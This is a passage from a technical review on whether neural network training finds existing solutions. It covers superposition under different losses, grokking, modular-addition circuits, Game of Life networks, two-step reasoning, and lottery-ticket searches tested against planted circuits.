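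Some of those neurons also read another active input and give a wrong value. With d neurons, each one reads a given input with probability log²m/√d, so about log⁴m neurons read any given pair. The share of these that also read another active input is at most about s log²m/√d, which is small once d is well above s² log⁴m. For large m, that threshold is far below the number of pairs.

Such savings have a limit. Adler and Shavit, in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove that computing m′ functions of this kind takes at least m′ log m′ parameters, up to a constant factor. If n neurons feed into n others, there are n² weights between them, so n must be at least about √(m′ log m′). Hänni and colleagues' layer can have fewer neurons than this because each pair gets its own set of output weights, which aren't included in the neuron count.

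### A trained example that did not hold up

These constructions don't show that training finds such solutions. In 2025, Braun and colleagues proposed as an example a trained network with 100 inputs and one layer of 50 ReLU neurons. Each input is usually zero and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1, and the network must output x + ReLU(x) for each input x. A residual connection, which carries the inputs past the neurons, supplies the x term. A network that computes 50 of the ReLUs exactly and ignores the other 50 has a squared error of 1/12, or 0.083, per active input. The trained network reached about 0.06 and treated all the inputs alike, so it seemed to be computing 100 functions.

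*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2025) traced the advantage to a side effect of the residual connection. The model stored its inputs along random directions that were not quite perpendicular, so the connection mixed them slightly. The neurons had to correct for this, which amounts to learning ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M mixes the inputs. The advantage grew with the size of M and vanished without it. When the team trained a network with the mixing term and then continued training without it, the error rose at once to 0.083 or above.

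So the example did not show computation in superposition, and removing M did not produce it. This left three possible explanations: the 50 neurons could not do better, the optimiser did not find a better solution, or squared error did not favour one.

### Changing only the exponent

In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection, so the target was exactly ReLU(x), and then changed the loss. Their network has 100 inputs, 50 ReLU neurons without biases, and 100 outputs. Each input is active with probability 0.02, so two are active on average. They trained the network with Adam for 100,000 steps on batches of 8,192 examples.

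With squared error, the network learned 50 of the functions almost perfectly and ignored the other 50. With the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well. To measure how evenly the error was spread, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim divided the standard deviation of the errors on the 100 inputs by the mean error. This ratio is 0 if all the errors are equal, and 1 if half are zero and the rest are equal. It was 0.999 for squared error. For exponents 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8, it was between 0.028 and 0.046 and barely changed between random seeds.

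### How 50 neurons serve 100 inputs

In the network trained on the fourth-power loss, the incoming weights cluster around 0.34 and −0.02. Each input has large weights to between five and seven neurons, which form its codeword, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. A positive input activates the neurons in its codeword, and the output weights use this pattern to identify the input. A negative input pushes the same neurons below zero, so they stay off and the output is close to zero, as ReLU requires.

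Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim confirmed with a swap test that the codeword identifies the input. For every pair of inputs with codewords of equal length, they placed the activations from the first input on the neurons of the second input's codeword. The largest output was always that of the second input.

The output weights nearly match a scaled copy of the pseudoinverse of the incoming weights, the linear map that comes closest to undoing them. We can therefore describe most of the network with the codewords and three numbers: one value for weights inside a codeword, one for weights outside it, and a scale for the pseudoinverse. A network built this way has 1.13 times the loss of the trained one, compared with about 28 times for a network that handles half the inputs perfectly.

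The three numbers don't include the codewords, which take 5,000 yes-or-no entries, but the exact choice of codewords matters little. Designed codewords with five neurons each and small overlaps reached 1.12 times the trained loss, while random ones with no control of overlaps reached 1.90 times. The designed networks are constructions in the sense used for parity, but here training did slightly better than any of them. The trained weights vary within each group in ways that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim only partly explain.

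### Which network has the lower squared error?

The architecture and optimiser were the same in both cases, so the network trained on squared error could have represented the shared solution, even though it failed to handle all the inputs. To tell whether the objective or the optimiser caused that failure, we need to compare the squared error of the two solutions.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim do not report this comparison. Their plot of squared error includes only the error at an input's own output, and only when that input is positive. It omits the small false signals that an active input causes at the other 99 outputs. The shared network looks far better by this measure, but that does not show that training on squared error missed a better solution.

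In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) trained the same kind of network with an activation probability of 0.01. They used five seeds for each loss and measured the full squared error. The table combines their figures with those of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim.

| Measure | Half the inputs handled | All inputs handled |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of error across inputs | 0.999 | 0.031 |
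| Squared error, activation probability 0.01 | 0.00083 | 0.00119 |
| Fourth-power error relative to the trained network, activation probability 0.02 | about 28 | 1 |

The shared solution has a squared error about 43% higher than the alternative, so perfectly minimising squared error would not produce it. Its absence is therefore a result of the loss rather than a failure of training.

A short calculation shows why. Suppose one input is active, with a positive value v. Because the network has no biases, its outputs are v times one column of the matrix

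B = W_out ReLU(W_in)

where W_in and W_out hold the incoming and outgoing weights. Perfect answers would require B to be the 100 × 100 identity matrix, which has rank 100. But B has rank at most 50, because everything passes through 50 neurons. Computing all 100 functions exactly is therefore a representational limit after all, and only an approximate version of the target is representable.

The total squared difference between a rank-50 matrix and the 100 × 100 identity matrix is at least 50. A network that handles half the inputs perfectly reaches that minimum, so no other weights can give a lower squared error when only one input is active.

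Sharing can at best tie. Suppose an active input of size 1 produces g at its own output, with the same g for every input. A theorem that Borobia and colleagues prove implies that the squares of its false signals at the other outputs then add up to at least g² on average. The squared error is at least

(1 − g)² + g²

which is lowest at g = ½, where it equals ½. The average for a network that handles half the inputs is also ½. When several inputs are active, a negative input can switch off neurons that a positive one needs, which harms only a network that shares neurons. That probably breaks the tie.

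The fourth power changes the result because it makes many small errors much cheaper than one large error. If the false signals are spread evenly over 99 outputs, the error becomes

(1 − g)⁴ + g⁴/99

Its minimum is about 0.006, at g = 0.82, compared with ½ for handling half the inputs. The trained network's outputs were about 0.81 times the correct values, very close to this prediction. By the same calculation, sharing gives a lower loss for any exponent above 2, which fits the results for all five exponents tried. The calculation overstates the advantage of sharing, giving a factor of about 90 when the measured factor was 28, probably because false signals add up when several inputs are active.

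With g = 0.81, the formula for squared error also gives a rough value for the missing comparison. An input is positive with probability p/2, and v² then averages 1/3, so the squared error per output is about 0.69 × p/6. For p = 0.01 this is 0.00115, close to the measured 0.00119. For p = 0.02 it is 0.0023, compared with 0.0017 for handling half the inputs, so the ranking should be the same in Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's setting.

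The mixing term in the earlier example avoids this limit by changing the target. For a single positive input, B now has to approximate the identity plus M, which stretches some directions and shrinks others. A rank-50 matrix can reproduce the stretched directions and drop the shrunken ones, which leaves less error than before. Bhagat and colleagues found that the trained neurons concentrated on about 50 leading directions of M.

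### What the fourth power is good for

The half-and-half network has the lower squared error, but it is worse at detecting which inputs are on. Borobia and colleagues set some inputs to 1 and the rest to 0, and counted an input as detected if its output was at least ½. With up to three inputs on, the shared network identified exactly which ones in at least 95% of trials. The half-and-half network failed about half the time with only one on, as we would expect if it ignores half the inputs.

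In networks of 50 to 400 neurons, Borobia and colleagues also tested whether a linear rule could detect every input from the neurons' incoming signals. After fourth-power training, the rule worked with up to four active inputs in networks of 50 neurons, and up to ten in networks of 400 neurons and 800 inputs. After squared-error training, at least one input was undetectable once two were active. With random, untrained weights, the rule worked with up to three active inputs at the smaller size and eight at the larger. Much of the ability to tell inputs apart therefore comes from spreading them over many neurons at random, and fourth-power training raises the limit by one or two active inputs.

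### The AND of every pair: training finds another circuit

In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks on Hänni and colleagues' task of computing the AND of every pair of inputs. The main setting had 100 inputs with exactly three on, 1,000 neurons, and a separate set of output weights for each pair. Since most pairs have both inputs off, Newgas weighted the loss so that the groups of pairs with zero, one and two active inputs counted equally, and also used some weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training.

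Training found a solution unlike the sparse construction. Every neuron was connected to every input, with one of two weights that seemed to be assigned at random. Typically, about three quarters of the weights were 0.1 and the rest were −0.25. For any two inputs v₁ and v₂, the neurons therefore fall into four classes according to their weights on those inputs. With a bias of 0.05 and all other inputs off, their outputs are as follows.

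| v₁, v₂ | Both weights 0.1 | 0.1 and −0.25 | −0.25 and 0.1 | Both weights −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0, 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the first and last classes, subtracting the middle two and multiplying by 4 gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is the AND of the two inputs. The third active input adds noise, which the output weights reduce by averaging over many neurons in each class. Other combinations of the four classes give other logical functions of the same inputs.

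Newgas argues that this dense circuit is less noisy than the sparse construction. By his approximate formulas, the variance of its noise shrinks as 1/d, while the sparse construction's shrinks only as 1/√d. That argument applies to very large networks. With 100 inputs, three of them on, and 1,000 neurons, the same formulas give the dense circuit more than 60 times the variance of the sparse construction. The sparse construction also isn't sparse at that size, since each neuron would connect to a given input with probability 0.67. The formulas therefore don't explain why training produced the dense circuit in this experiment.

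The dense circuit also appeared with 4,950 neurons, enough to give each pair its own neuron and compute every AND exactly. Training therefore found an approximate solution even though an exact one existed. The optimiser may have failed, or weight decay may favour a circuit made of many small weights. Comparing the full objective at the two solutions, as in the tests that start from correct weights, would show which explanation is right.

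The circuit also depends on how many inputs are active. When ten or more of the 100 inputs were active, and especially when the network had no more neurons than inputs, training started to produce cruder solutions. Some networks approximated the AND of two inputs as 0.4 times their sum. In others, training changed only the output weights and left the incoming weights at their random starting values.

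*Neural Networks Learn Bloom Filters* (Gibson, 2026) found binary codewords on a different task. The network receives a few tokens from a large vocabulary, each with a random positive strength, and must assign equal probability to those tokens and zero probability to all others. The trained network assigns each token a small, apparently random set of neurons. Its hidden layer marks every neuron that belongs to at least one input token, whatever the tokens' strengths, and a token gets a high score if all of its neurons are marked.

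A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for storing sets, works the same way. Suppose the input tokens have the neuron sets {1, 4, 6} and {2, 4, 7}, so neurons 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7 are marked. A third token with the set {1, 2, 7} also gets a high score, although it was not in the input. The trained network's rare errors were of this kind, and the wrongly included token got about the same probability as the real ones. Gibson also wrote out explicit weights for a Bloom filter, and the pattern of large weights in the trained network matched this design. However, the network's probabilities are closer to equal than Gibson's analysis predicts, so the design does not fully explain the network.

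Gibson trained on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows without limit as the probability of a correct token approaches zero. Ignoring half the vocabulary would make this loss very large, so training on it may lead to shared neurons for much the same reason as training on the fourth power does.

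## Longer training, wider networks and partly formed circuits

A failed training run shows that one network, from one set of starting weights, had not learned the target when training stopped. A longer run, a wider network or another random seed might have succeeded. Researchers can measure how much each of these matters on small tasks with known solutions.

### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a 2-layer transformer on tables of operations such as division modulo 97. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the network had to learn from examples how the numbers are related. It trained on half of the table and had to fill in the rest. It got almost all of the training half right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it improved very little for the first 100,000 steps and needed about a million to get almost everything right. Power and colleagues called this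 delayed success grokking. According to Quanta Magazine (2024), OpenAI researchers discovered it by accident when they trained a small network for far longer than usual.

Most of the paper's other runs stopped after 100,000 steps, at which point this one would have looked like a failure. It is an extreme example, because the team turned off weight decay to show how late success can come. The delay also depends heavily on the amount of training data. On one task, with 25% to 30% of the table in the training set, removing one percentage point of data raised the median training time by 40% to 50%. Cutting the training set from 30% to 25% of the table therefore makes training about five to eight times as long.

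Networks trained on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 never generalised, even when the training set contained 95% of the table. They memorised that 95%, so they could almost certainly represent the whole table. But with three seeds and 100,000 steps per run, we can't tell whether they would have generalised eventually.

The delay can vary on the same task. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks. They relate grokking to the overall size of the weights. Large weights can fit the training data well, but the loss on new data is low only within a middle range of sizes.

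### Adding on a circle

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains how a 1-layer transformer adds two numbers modulo 113. The algorithm is easier to follow modulo 5, where 3 + 4 = 2.

1. The network places each number on a circle and stores the cosine and sine of its angle. With steps of 72°, 3 is at 216° and 4 is at 288°.
2. It finds the cosine and sine of the combined angle by multiplying the stored values, using cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and the matching formula for the sine. Here the cosine is (−0.81)(0.31) − (−0.59)(−0.95) = −0.81 and the sine is 0.59, which is the point at 144°.
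3. It gives each possible answer c a score equal to the cosine of the angle between that point and c. The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others.
4. It does the same with other step sizes, called frequencies, and adds up the scores.

| Possible answer | Steps of 72° | Steps of 144° | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
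| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

Modulo 113, a single frequency gives the closest wrong answers a score of 0.998, which is hard to distinguish from the right answer's score of 1. The closest wrong answers differ from one frequency to another, so adding several frequencies separates the right answer from the rest. The network used five, and a weighted sum of their cosines explains 95% of the variation in its output scores. Removing any one of the five from the outputs raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%.

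### The circuit grows before accuracy rises

Nanda and colleagues then used the five frequencies to define two measures, which they applied to earlier stages of training. Restricted loss is the loss when the outputs keep only the five frequencies, so it falls as the circle algorithm improves. Excluded loss is the training loss when the outputs keep everything except those frequencies, so it rises as the network relies less on memorised answers.

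| Steps | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | flat | flat | starts to fall | rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The circuit was forming throughout these 8,000 steps, although neither the training loss nor the test loss showed it. The sum of squared weights fell during this time, which suggests that weight decay was driving the change. The circle algorithm needs smaller weights than memorisation does, so the objective favoured it, but the optimiser took thousands of steps to reach it. Networks learning small hidden parities also make progress that the loss doesn't show.

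Networks trained without regularisation did not grok in these experiments. Power and colleagues' division network grokked without weight decay, but it trained for about a million steps, compared with 40,000 in Nanda and colleagues' main runs. Its small batches also added noise, which may have helped. A network that fails to grok in a short run without regularisation might therefore still grok with longer training.

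Both measures have a serious practical drawback because they depend on the five frequencies, which the researchers identified in the finished network. Someone watching the run at step 5,000 would not have known which frequencies to keep. Nanda and colleagues also tracked how strongly the weights were concentrated on a few frequencies, whichever those were, but this rose sharply only in the last phase. The sum of squared weights fell earlier and can be computed without knowing the algorithm, but it doesn't show what the network is learning. The paper also gives no way to predict when the sudden improvement will come.

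### The clock and the pizza

A researcher looking for the circle algorithm may also find a different one that works just as well. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained many transformers to add modulo 59. They call the circle algorithm the clock, because it adds angles as a clock adds hours. Some of their networks instead used a method called the pizza, which also places the numbers on a circle but then takes the midpoint between the two numbers being added.

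Modulo 5, the midpoint of 3 and 4 lies in the direction 252°. Doubling that gives 504°, which is the same direction as 144°, the position of 2. The midpoint of 0 and 2 lies in the direction 72°, and doubling that also gives 144°. Midpoints of pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, and the areas around these lines look like pizza slices.

The clock has to multiply, which attention can do. The pizza can double the angle using only absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is within about 0.17 of cos 2t, and two ReLU units give an absolute value. The price is that the midpoint of two numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle is close to the centre, where its direction is hard to read. If w is the angle of one step, the scores for a possible answer c are

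clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the pizza's score shrinks as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. Networks use several circles, which compensates for this because two numbers that are opposite on one circle may be close on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a pizza network with only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

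The extra factor also helps distinguish the two algorithms. In a network with constant attention, the score for the right answer depended strongly on a − b, as the pizza formula predicts. That formula explained 99% of the variation in each circle's scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. In a standard transformer, the score depended much less on a − b. A second test compares how the output responds to small changes in each of the two input vectors. The pizza algorithm responds equally to both, but constant attention already adds the two vectors with equal weight, so this test is weaker evidence of which algorithm the network learned.

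Zhong and colleagues then mixed constant and learned attention in different proportions. Networks with mostly constant attention used the pizza, and those with mostly learned attention used the clock, with a fairly sharp switch between them. Wider networks needed more learned attention before they switched to the clock. Both methods were rarer than this suggests, because only 34% of the 1-layer transformers, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in circles by the paper's strict criterion. Some of the others placed them along a line or a more complicated curve. So not finding a clock in a network is weak evidence that it hasn't learned to add.

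Later papers disagree about how different the two methods are. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) argues that both compute the same map, from a pair of angles to their sum, through different intermediate steps. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also looks for a single algorithm behind the different networks. Both networks learned to add angles on a circle, but only the clock does it by multiplying cosines and sines. Whether training found the target algorithm therefore depends on whether researchers define it to include that multiplication.

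### The Game of Life

Conway's Game of Life is played on a grid of live and dead cells. At each step, a cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes or stays alive, a cell with two keeps its state, and every other cell is dead. Springer and Kenyon (2020), in *It's Hard for Neural Networks To Learn the Game of Life*, wrote out a network with only 25 weights that follows this rule. Let N be the number of live neighbours, and let C be 1 if the cell itself is alive and 0 otherwise. The first layer computes

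h₁ = ReLU(N + C/10 − 3), h₂ = ReLU(N + C − 2)

and the second computes ReLU(h₂ − 10h₁).

| Live neighbours | Cell now | h₁ | h₂ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | dead | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | alive | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | dead | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | alive | 0.1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | dead | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | alive | 1.1 | 3 | 0 |

With fewer than two live neighbours, h₂ is zero. With more than four, h₁ is larger still and the result stays at zero.

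Springer and Kenyon trained 64 networks of this minimal size from random weights, each on a million random boards. Three of them learned the rule perfectly. With three times as many filters (units that scan the whole board), more than half did. For predicting two steps ahead, no minimal network succeeded, and more than half learned the rule only with at least four times the minimal number of filters. For three to five steps, even 24 times the minimal number was not enough for more than half to succeed. Springer and Kenyon explain the benefit of width with the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a larger network is more likely to contain a small part whose starting weights happen to let it learn the task.

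Other changes helped without adding weights. When 35% of the cells on the training boards were alive, the minimal network's success rate rose to 14%. Springer and Kenyon suggest that such boards contain more of the informative cases, in which a cell has two or three live neighbours. *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning* (2024), which studies only minimal networks, reports that a single board can be enough to learn the rule.

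In *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to Learn Game of Life Dynamics*, Ahmed and Davis (2026) kept the minimal layout and replaced ReLU with other activation functions. ReLU failed in all 16 runs. PReLU, which lets the network learn a slope for negative inputs, succeeded in 124 of 128. An adjustable quadratic function succeeded in all 128, with 34 trainable numbers instead of 25. Changing the activation function, like widening the network, can therefore make the rule learnable.

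ReLU networks may fail partly because some units get stuck at zero, where they have no gradient, as in the parity run that settled at ½. Using a fixed slope of 0.25 for negative inputs, which adds no trainable parameters, raised the success rate to 59%. But stuck units can't be the whole explanation, because networks with smooth activation functions, the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent, also failed in every run.

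Springer and Kenyon reversed the sign of one weight in a minimal network that had already learned the rule. When they resumed training, about 90% of the attempts failed to recover the rule. Training can remain at the solution but seldom returns to it after a single large change.

### Two-step questions

More training doesn't help if no training example requires the missing part of a circuit. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) studied questions that combine two facts, such as "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964". Given "Barack", "wife" and "birth year", the network must answer "1964" without first writing "Michelle".

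An 8-layer transformer was trained on 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities. It was also trained on two-step questions built from 95% of the facts, while the other 5% appeared in training only as single facts. One test used new two-step questions built from the 95%, and the other used two-step questions built from the 5%.

The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but at that point it got at most 9.2% of the new combinations right. After about 50 times as many steps, it got nearly all of them right. It still got none of the combinations of the 5% right after two million steps. Larger networks learned in fewer steps but had the same gap between the two kinds of combinations.

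To find the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced one internal state at a time with the corresponding state from a different question and checked whether the answer changed. The lower layers look up the first fact and store Michelle at the position of the first relation. The upper layers then use Michelle and the second relation to look up 1964. The middle state already contained Michelle before grokking, but the answer hardly depended on it until the second step developed during grokking.

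The two-step circuit saves storage. With 273,600 two-step questions in training, a network that memorises everything has to store 313,600 answers. A network that combines facts needs to store at most 80,000, because it keeps each fact once in the lower layers and once in the upper layers. Weight decay therefore favours combining, and more strongly when there are more questions per fact. At 18 questions per fact, the network got 96.7% of the new combinations right before it had finished fitting the training data. *Grokking in the Wild* (2025) similarly adds data to encourage grokking on questions about real text.

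The same saving explains the failure on the 5%. The network still finds the middle entity for these questions, but its upper layers have no copy of the second fact, because no training question needed one there. Those layers already hold copies of many other facts, so 2,000 more would almost certainly fit. More training on the same examples should not help, because the network can answer them without these copies and weight decay favours leaving them out, as with the parity rules that the training strings never triggered.

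A comparison task supports this explanation. The same kind of network also succeeded on the held-out facts when the task was to determine which of two people is older. It can look up both ages at once in the lower layers, so one copy of each fact is enough.

A result in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) also fits. Networks can answer two-step questions when only the first fact is new to such questions, but not when the second fact is. The paper adds that showing networks the facts in the second-step position is not enough on its own to close this gap.

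### Sharing weights across layers

If the upper layers have the same weights as the lower ones, any fact stored for the first step is also available for the second. Wang and colleagues gave layers 5 to 8 the weights of layers 1 to 4. The network then began to answer questions about the held-out 5%, though much later than it did for the other new combinations.

Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, confirmed this with a network that runs a 4-layer block several times. The network learned in three stages. It memorised the training questions, then solved new combinations of the 95%, and finally solved combinations of the 5%. The last stage took about 7,000 passes through the data with two repetitions of the block and about 2,000 with four. An ordinary 8-layer transformer, which does as much computation as two repetitions, never got past the second stage.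 Stopping training at the second stage would therefore have led to the conclusion that sharing weights makes no difference.

In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) made the test harder by using two separate sets of 500 entities, with two-step training questions about only one of them. Their looped network's final accuracy was 71.1% on new questions about that set and 8.3% on questions about the other. Yet after the first loop, reading the internal state as if it were an output gave the correct middle entity a probability of almost 1, even on the second set.

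The problem was that this state pointed in a rather different direction from the entity's usual input vector. When Fu and colleagues replaced about half of the state with the usual vector of the highest-scoring entity, without further training, accuracy on both sets rose to nearly 100%. A network with 8.3% accuracy therefore had almost the whole circuit, and only the connection between its two halves was faulty.

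Longer training might have repaired that connection. The network trained on 20,000 examples 3,000 times each, or 60 million in total, while Kohli and colleagues' network with two repetitions needed about 2.2 billion. Fu and colleagues also used only two training questions per fact, and Wang and colleagues found that grokking is slower when the ratio of questions to facts is low. Fu and colleagues present the mismatch as a bottleneck of looped networks, but their result may partly reflect stopping one stage before the end of learning.

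It is also unclear how closely grokking is tied to the two-step circuit. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) finds that, among networks with shared weights, those that haven't grokked follow the same path on familiar facts as those that have. But Wang and colleagues had inferred that their network mostly memorised answers at first. The difference may come from the architecture.

### How many runs, and how long

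For a procedure whose runs all failed, the table shows the highest true success rate that would still produce that result at least 5% of the time.

| Failed runs, with no successes | Success rate that remains plausible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 64 | 4.6% |
| 128 | 2.3% |

Ahmed and Davis's 16 failures with ReLU are therefore consistent with Springer and Kenyon's 4.7% success rate. At that rate, a 95% chance of seeing at least one success requires 63 runs. Many of the negative results on other tasks come from five seeds or fewer, which is too few to tell whether training never finds a solution or finds it a third of the time.

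Running more seeds does not make up for training for too few steps. If Nanda and colleagues had stopped at step 9,000, a thousand runs with different seeds could all have failed in the same way. A report of a failure should therefore give the number of seeds, the number of steps and examples, the batch size and the weight decay, as well as the accuracy.

Internal measurements can help decide whether to continue a run if they track the missing part of the circuit. In Wang and colleagues' ordinary transformer, the middle entity was present even for the held-out facts, which might have suggested that the circuit was about to be completed. But the second facts were absent from the upper layers, and nothing in training would have put them there. A more useful measurement would test whether the upper layers can retrieve the second fact when given the right middle entity, and whether they improve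 at this during training.

If one network has already solved a task, researchers can take the measurement from the solved network and apply it to saved copies of a failed one. In the multiplication experiment, for example, they could measure how accurately the running value can be read from the failed network at each epoch. If that accuracy was still improving at epoch 60, the plateau may have been a delay. If it was also flat, there would be more reason to think training was stuck.

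## Hiding a known circuit in a network to test the search

When a search for a mask finds no working circuit, the circuit may be absent or the search may have missed it. Researchers can remove this doubt by first hiding a known circuit in the network, so they know that a solution exists and how few weights it needs.

Most experiments of this kind use networks with random weights. Large random networks contain many useful circuits, even though they haven't been trained.

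### Winning tickets

Springer and Kenyon used the lottery ticket hypothesis to explain why wider networks learn the Game of Life more often. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018), Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed that a large random network contains a much smaller one that can match its accuracy when trained alone from the same starting weights. To find such a "winning ticket", they repeatedly trained the network, removed the smallest weights and reset the others to their starting values. On handwritten digits, winning tickets kept up with the full network until only about 3% of the weights remained. With new random starting weights, the same small networks fell behind when 21% of the weights still remained.

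This method can find the ticket only after training the full network. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) reports strong support for the lottery ticket hypothesis but little progress towards a practical way to find tickets before training. Frankle no longer recommends research on the subject.

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, went further and conjectured that a large enough random network contains a subnetwork that does the task without training. Researchers call this a strong ticket, and a subnetwork that still needs training a weak ticket. Finding a strong ticket only requires choosing which weights to keep (the mask), and their random values stay unchanged.

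### Why a large random network contains a solution

Ramanujan and colleagues argued informally that if each subnetwork has a tiny probability q of being good enough, the chance that none of S subnetworks works is roughly (1 − q)^S. This chance approaches zero as the network gets wider, because S grows so fast with width. The argument is not a proof, because it treats overlapping subnetworks as independent. *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020) gave the first proof.

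Fischer and Burkholz (2021), in *Plant 'n' Seek*, prove a version that matches neurons one at a time. Suppose a target neuron has k weights and each must be right to within ε. If the random weights are spread evenly between −1 and 1, a random neuron matches with probability εᵏ, and the chance that none of N neurons matches is

(1 − εᵏ)ᴺ

With k = 3 and ε = 0.1, one random neuron in 1,000 matches, so 5,000 neurons almost certainly include a match. With k = 10, it takes 50 billion neurons to be as certain. The proof goes through the network layer by layer and is practical only for targets whose neurons have very few inputs.

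*Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (2020) needs far less width because it builds each target weight from several random ones. For example, if the target weight is 0.5, none of 0.83, −0.41, 0.12, −0.27 and 0.36 is close, but 0.83 − 0.41 − 0.27 + 0.36 = 0.51. The random network then only needs to be wider than the target by a logarithmic factor. However, the resulting circuit has more weights than the target, and it needs an extra layer for each target layer to add the weights together.

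None of these proofs provides a fast way to find the mask. *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* notes that finding an accurate subnetwork is NP-hard in the worst case, so probably no method is fast on every network.

### Edge-popup

Ramanujan and colleagues also introduced a search method called edge-popup. It gives every weight a score and keeps only the highest-scoring weights, a fixed share of each layer. Gradient descent adjusts only the scores, leaving the weights unchanged.

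Whether a weight is among the highest-scoring ones changes in jumps, so the true gradient with respect to its score is zero almost everywhere. Edge-popup ignores the jump and acts as if the score multiplied the weight directly. For a weight w from neuron u to neuron v, the update is

new score = score − α (∂L/∂Iᵥ) Zᵤ w

where Iᵥ is the input to v, Zᵤ is the output of u and α is the step size. Suppose the loss would fall if v's input rose, with ∂L/∂Iᵥ = −0.5, and α is 0.1. A weight that would contribute 0.8 to that input gains 0.04, and one that would contribute −0.3 loses 0.015. Weights that are switched off get updates too, so they can come back.

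Ramanujan and colleagues prove that swapping one weight for another lowers the loss on the current batch, provided that the swap changes the neuron's input only slightly. This guarantee covers single steps, so the search can still miss a circuit that needs several weights switched on at once. For example, a path might run from the input through neurons u and v to the output, with no biases and no other active connections to u or v. If the first and last weights are both off, v's output is zero, so the last weight's score gets no update. Changing u's input has no effect on the loss, so the first weight's score gets none either, even though switching on both weights would complete the path. This rarely happens when the mask keeps half the weights, because most neurons then have other connections, but it is a more serious problem when the mask keeps very few.

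On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, edge-popup found a mask that kept 20.6 million random weights and reached 73.3% accuracy, matching a trained network with 21.8 million weights. The full network that contained the mask reached 78.1% when trained. The search can therefore succeed on a large problem, but nobody knows how small or accurate the best mask in that network is.

### Planting a circuit without making it conspicuous

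Fischer and Burkholz built networks for which they knew a good mask. Simply copying the weights of a small working network into a large random one would make the copy easy to spot, because a few weights would have to produce an output as large as thousands of weights normally do together, so each would be unusually big.

They therefore looked for neurons in the random network that already resembled the target neurons apart from their scale. For a target neuron with weights θ and a candidate with weights m, the best scaling factor is

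λ = θ·m / ‖m‖²

and the method picks the candidate with the smallest distance between θ and λm. It then replaces m with θ/λ. For a target neuron with weights 3 and −2, a candidate with weights 0.32 and −0.18 gives λ ≈ 9.8, so the planted weights are 0.31 and −0.20. The neuron's output is now 9.8 times too small, and the method corrects for this in the next layer before looking for matches there.

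They designed three tasks:

- **ReLU.** The network computes ReLU(x) for a single number x.
- **Circle.** The network sorts points in a square into four classes by their distance from the centre. The planted circuit folds the square along one axis after another, which leaves the distance unchanged and moves all the points into a narrow wedge, where the distance is easy to estimate.
- **Helix.** The network turns one number into the three coordinates of a point on a spiral. The planted circuit approximates the curve with straight pieces.

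### What the searches found

Fischer and Burkholz tested edge-popup and five other pruning methods. Four of the five rank the weights and remove the lowest. Magnitude pruning ranks them by size, SNIP by how strongly the loss responds to switching each weight off, GraSP by a score that also uses second derivatives, and SynFlow by how much each weight contributes to the flow through the network. The fifth removes weights at random, for comparison.

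The main experiments used networks with five layers of weights and 100 neurons in each hidden layer. The table gives the smallest share of the weights with which any method succeeded.

| Procedure | ReLU | Circle | Helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known solution | 0.02% | below 1% | below 1% |
| Prune once, no training | none | none | none |
| Prune once, then train | 10% | 10% | none |
| Ten rounds of pruning and training | 10% | planted size | 10% at best |
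| Edge-popup, no weight training | none | 50% | none |
| Edge-popup, removing weights gradually | none | 10% | none |

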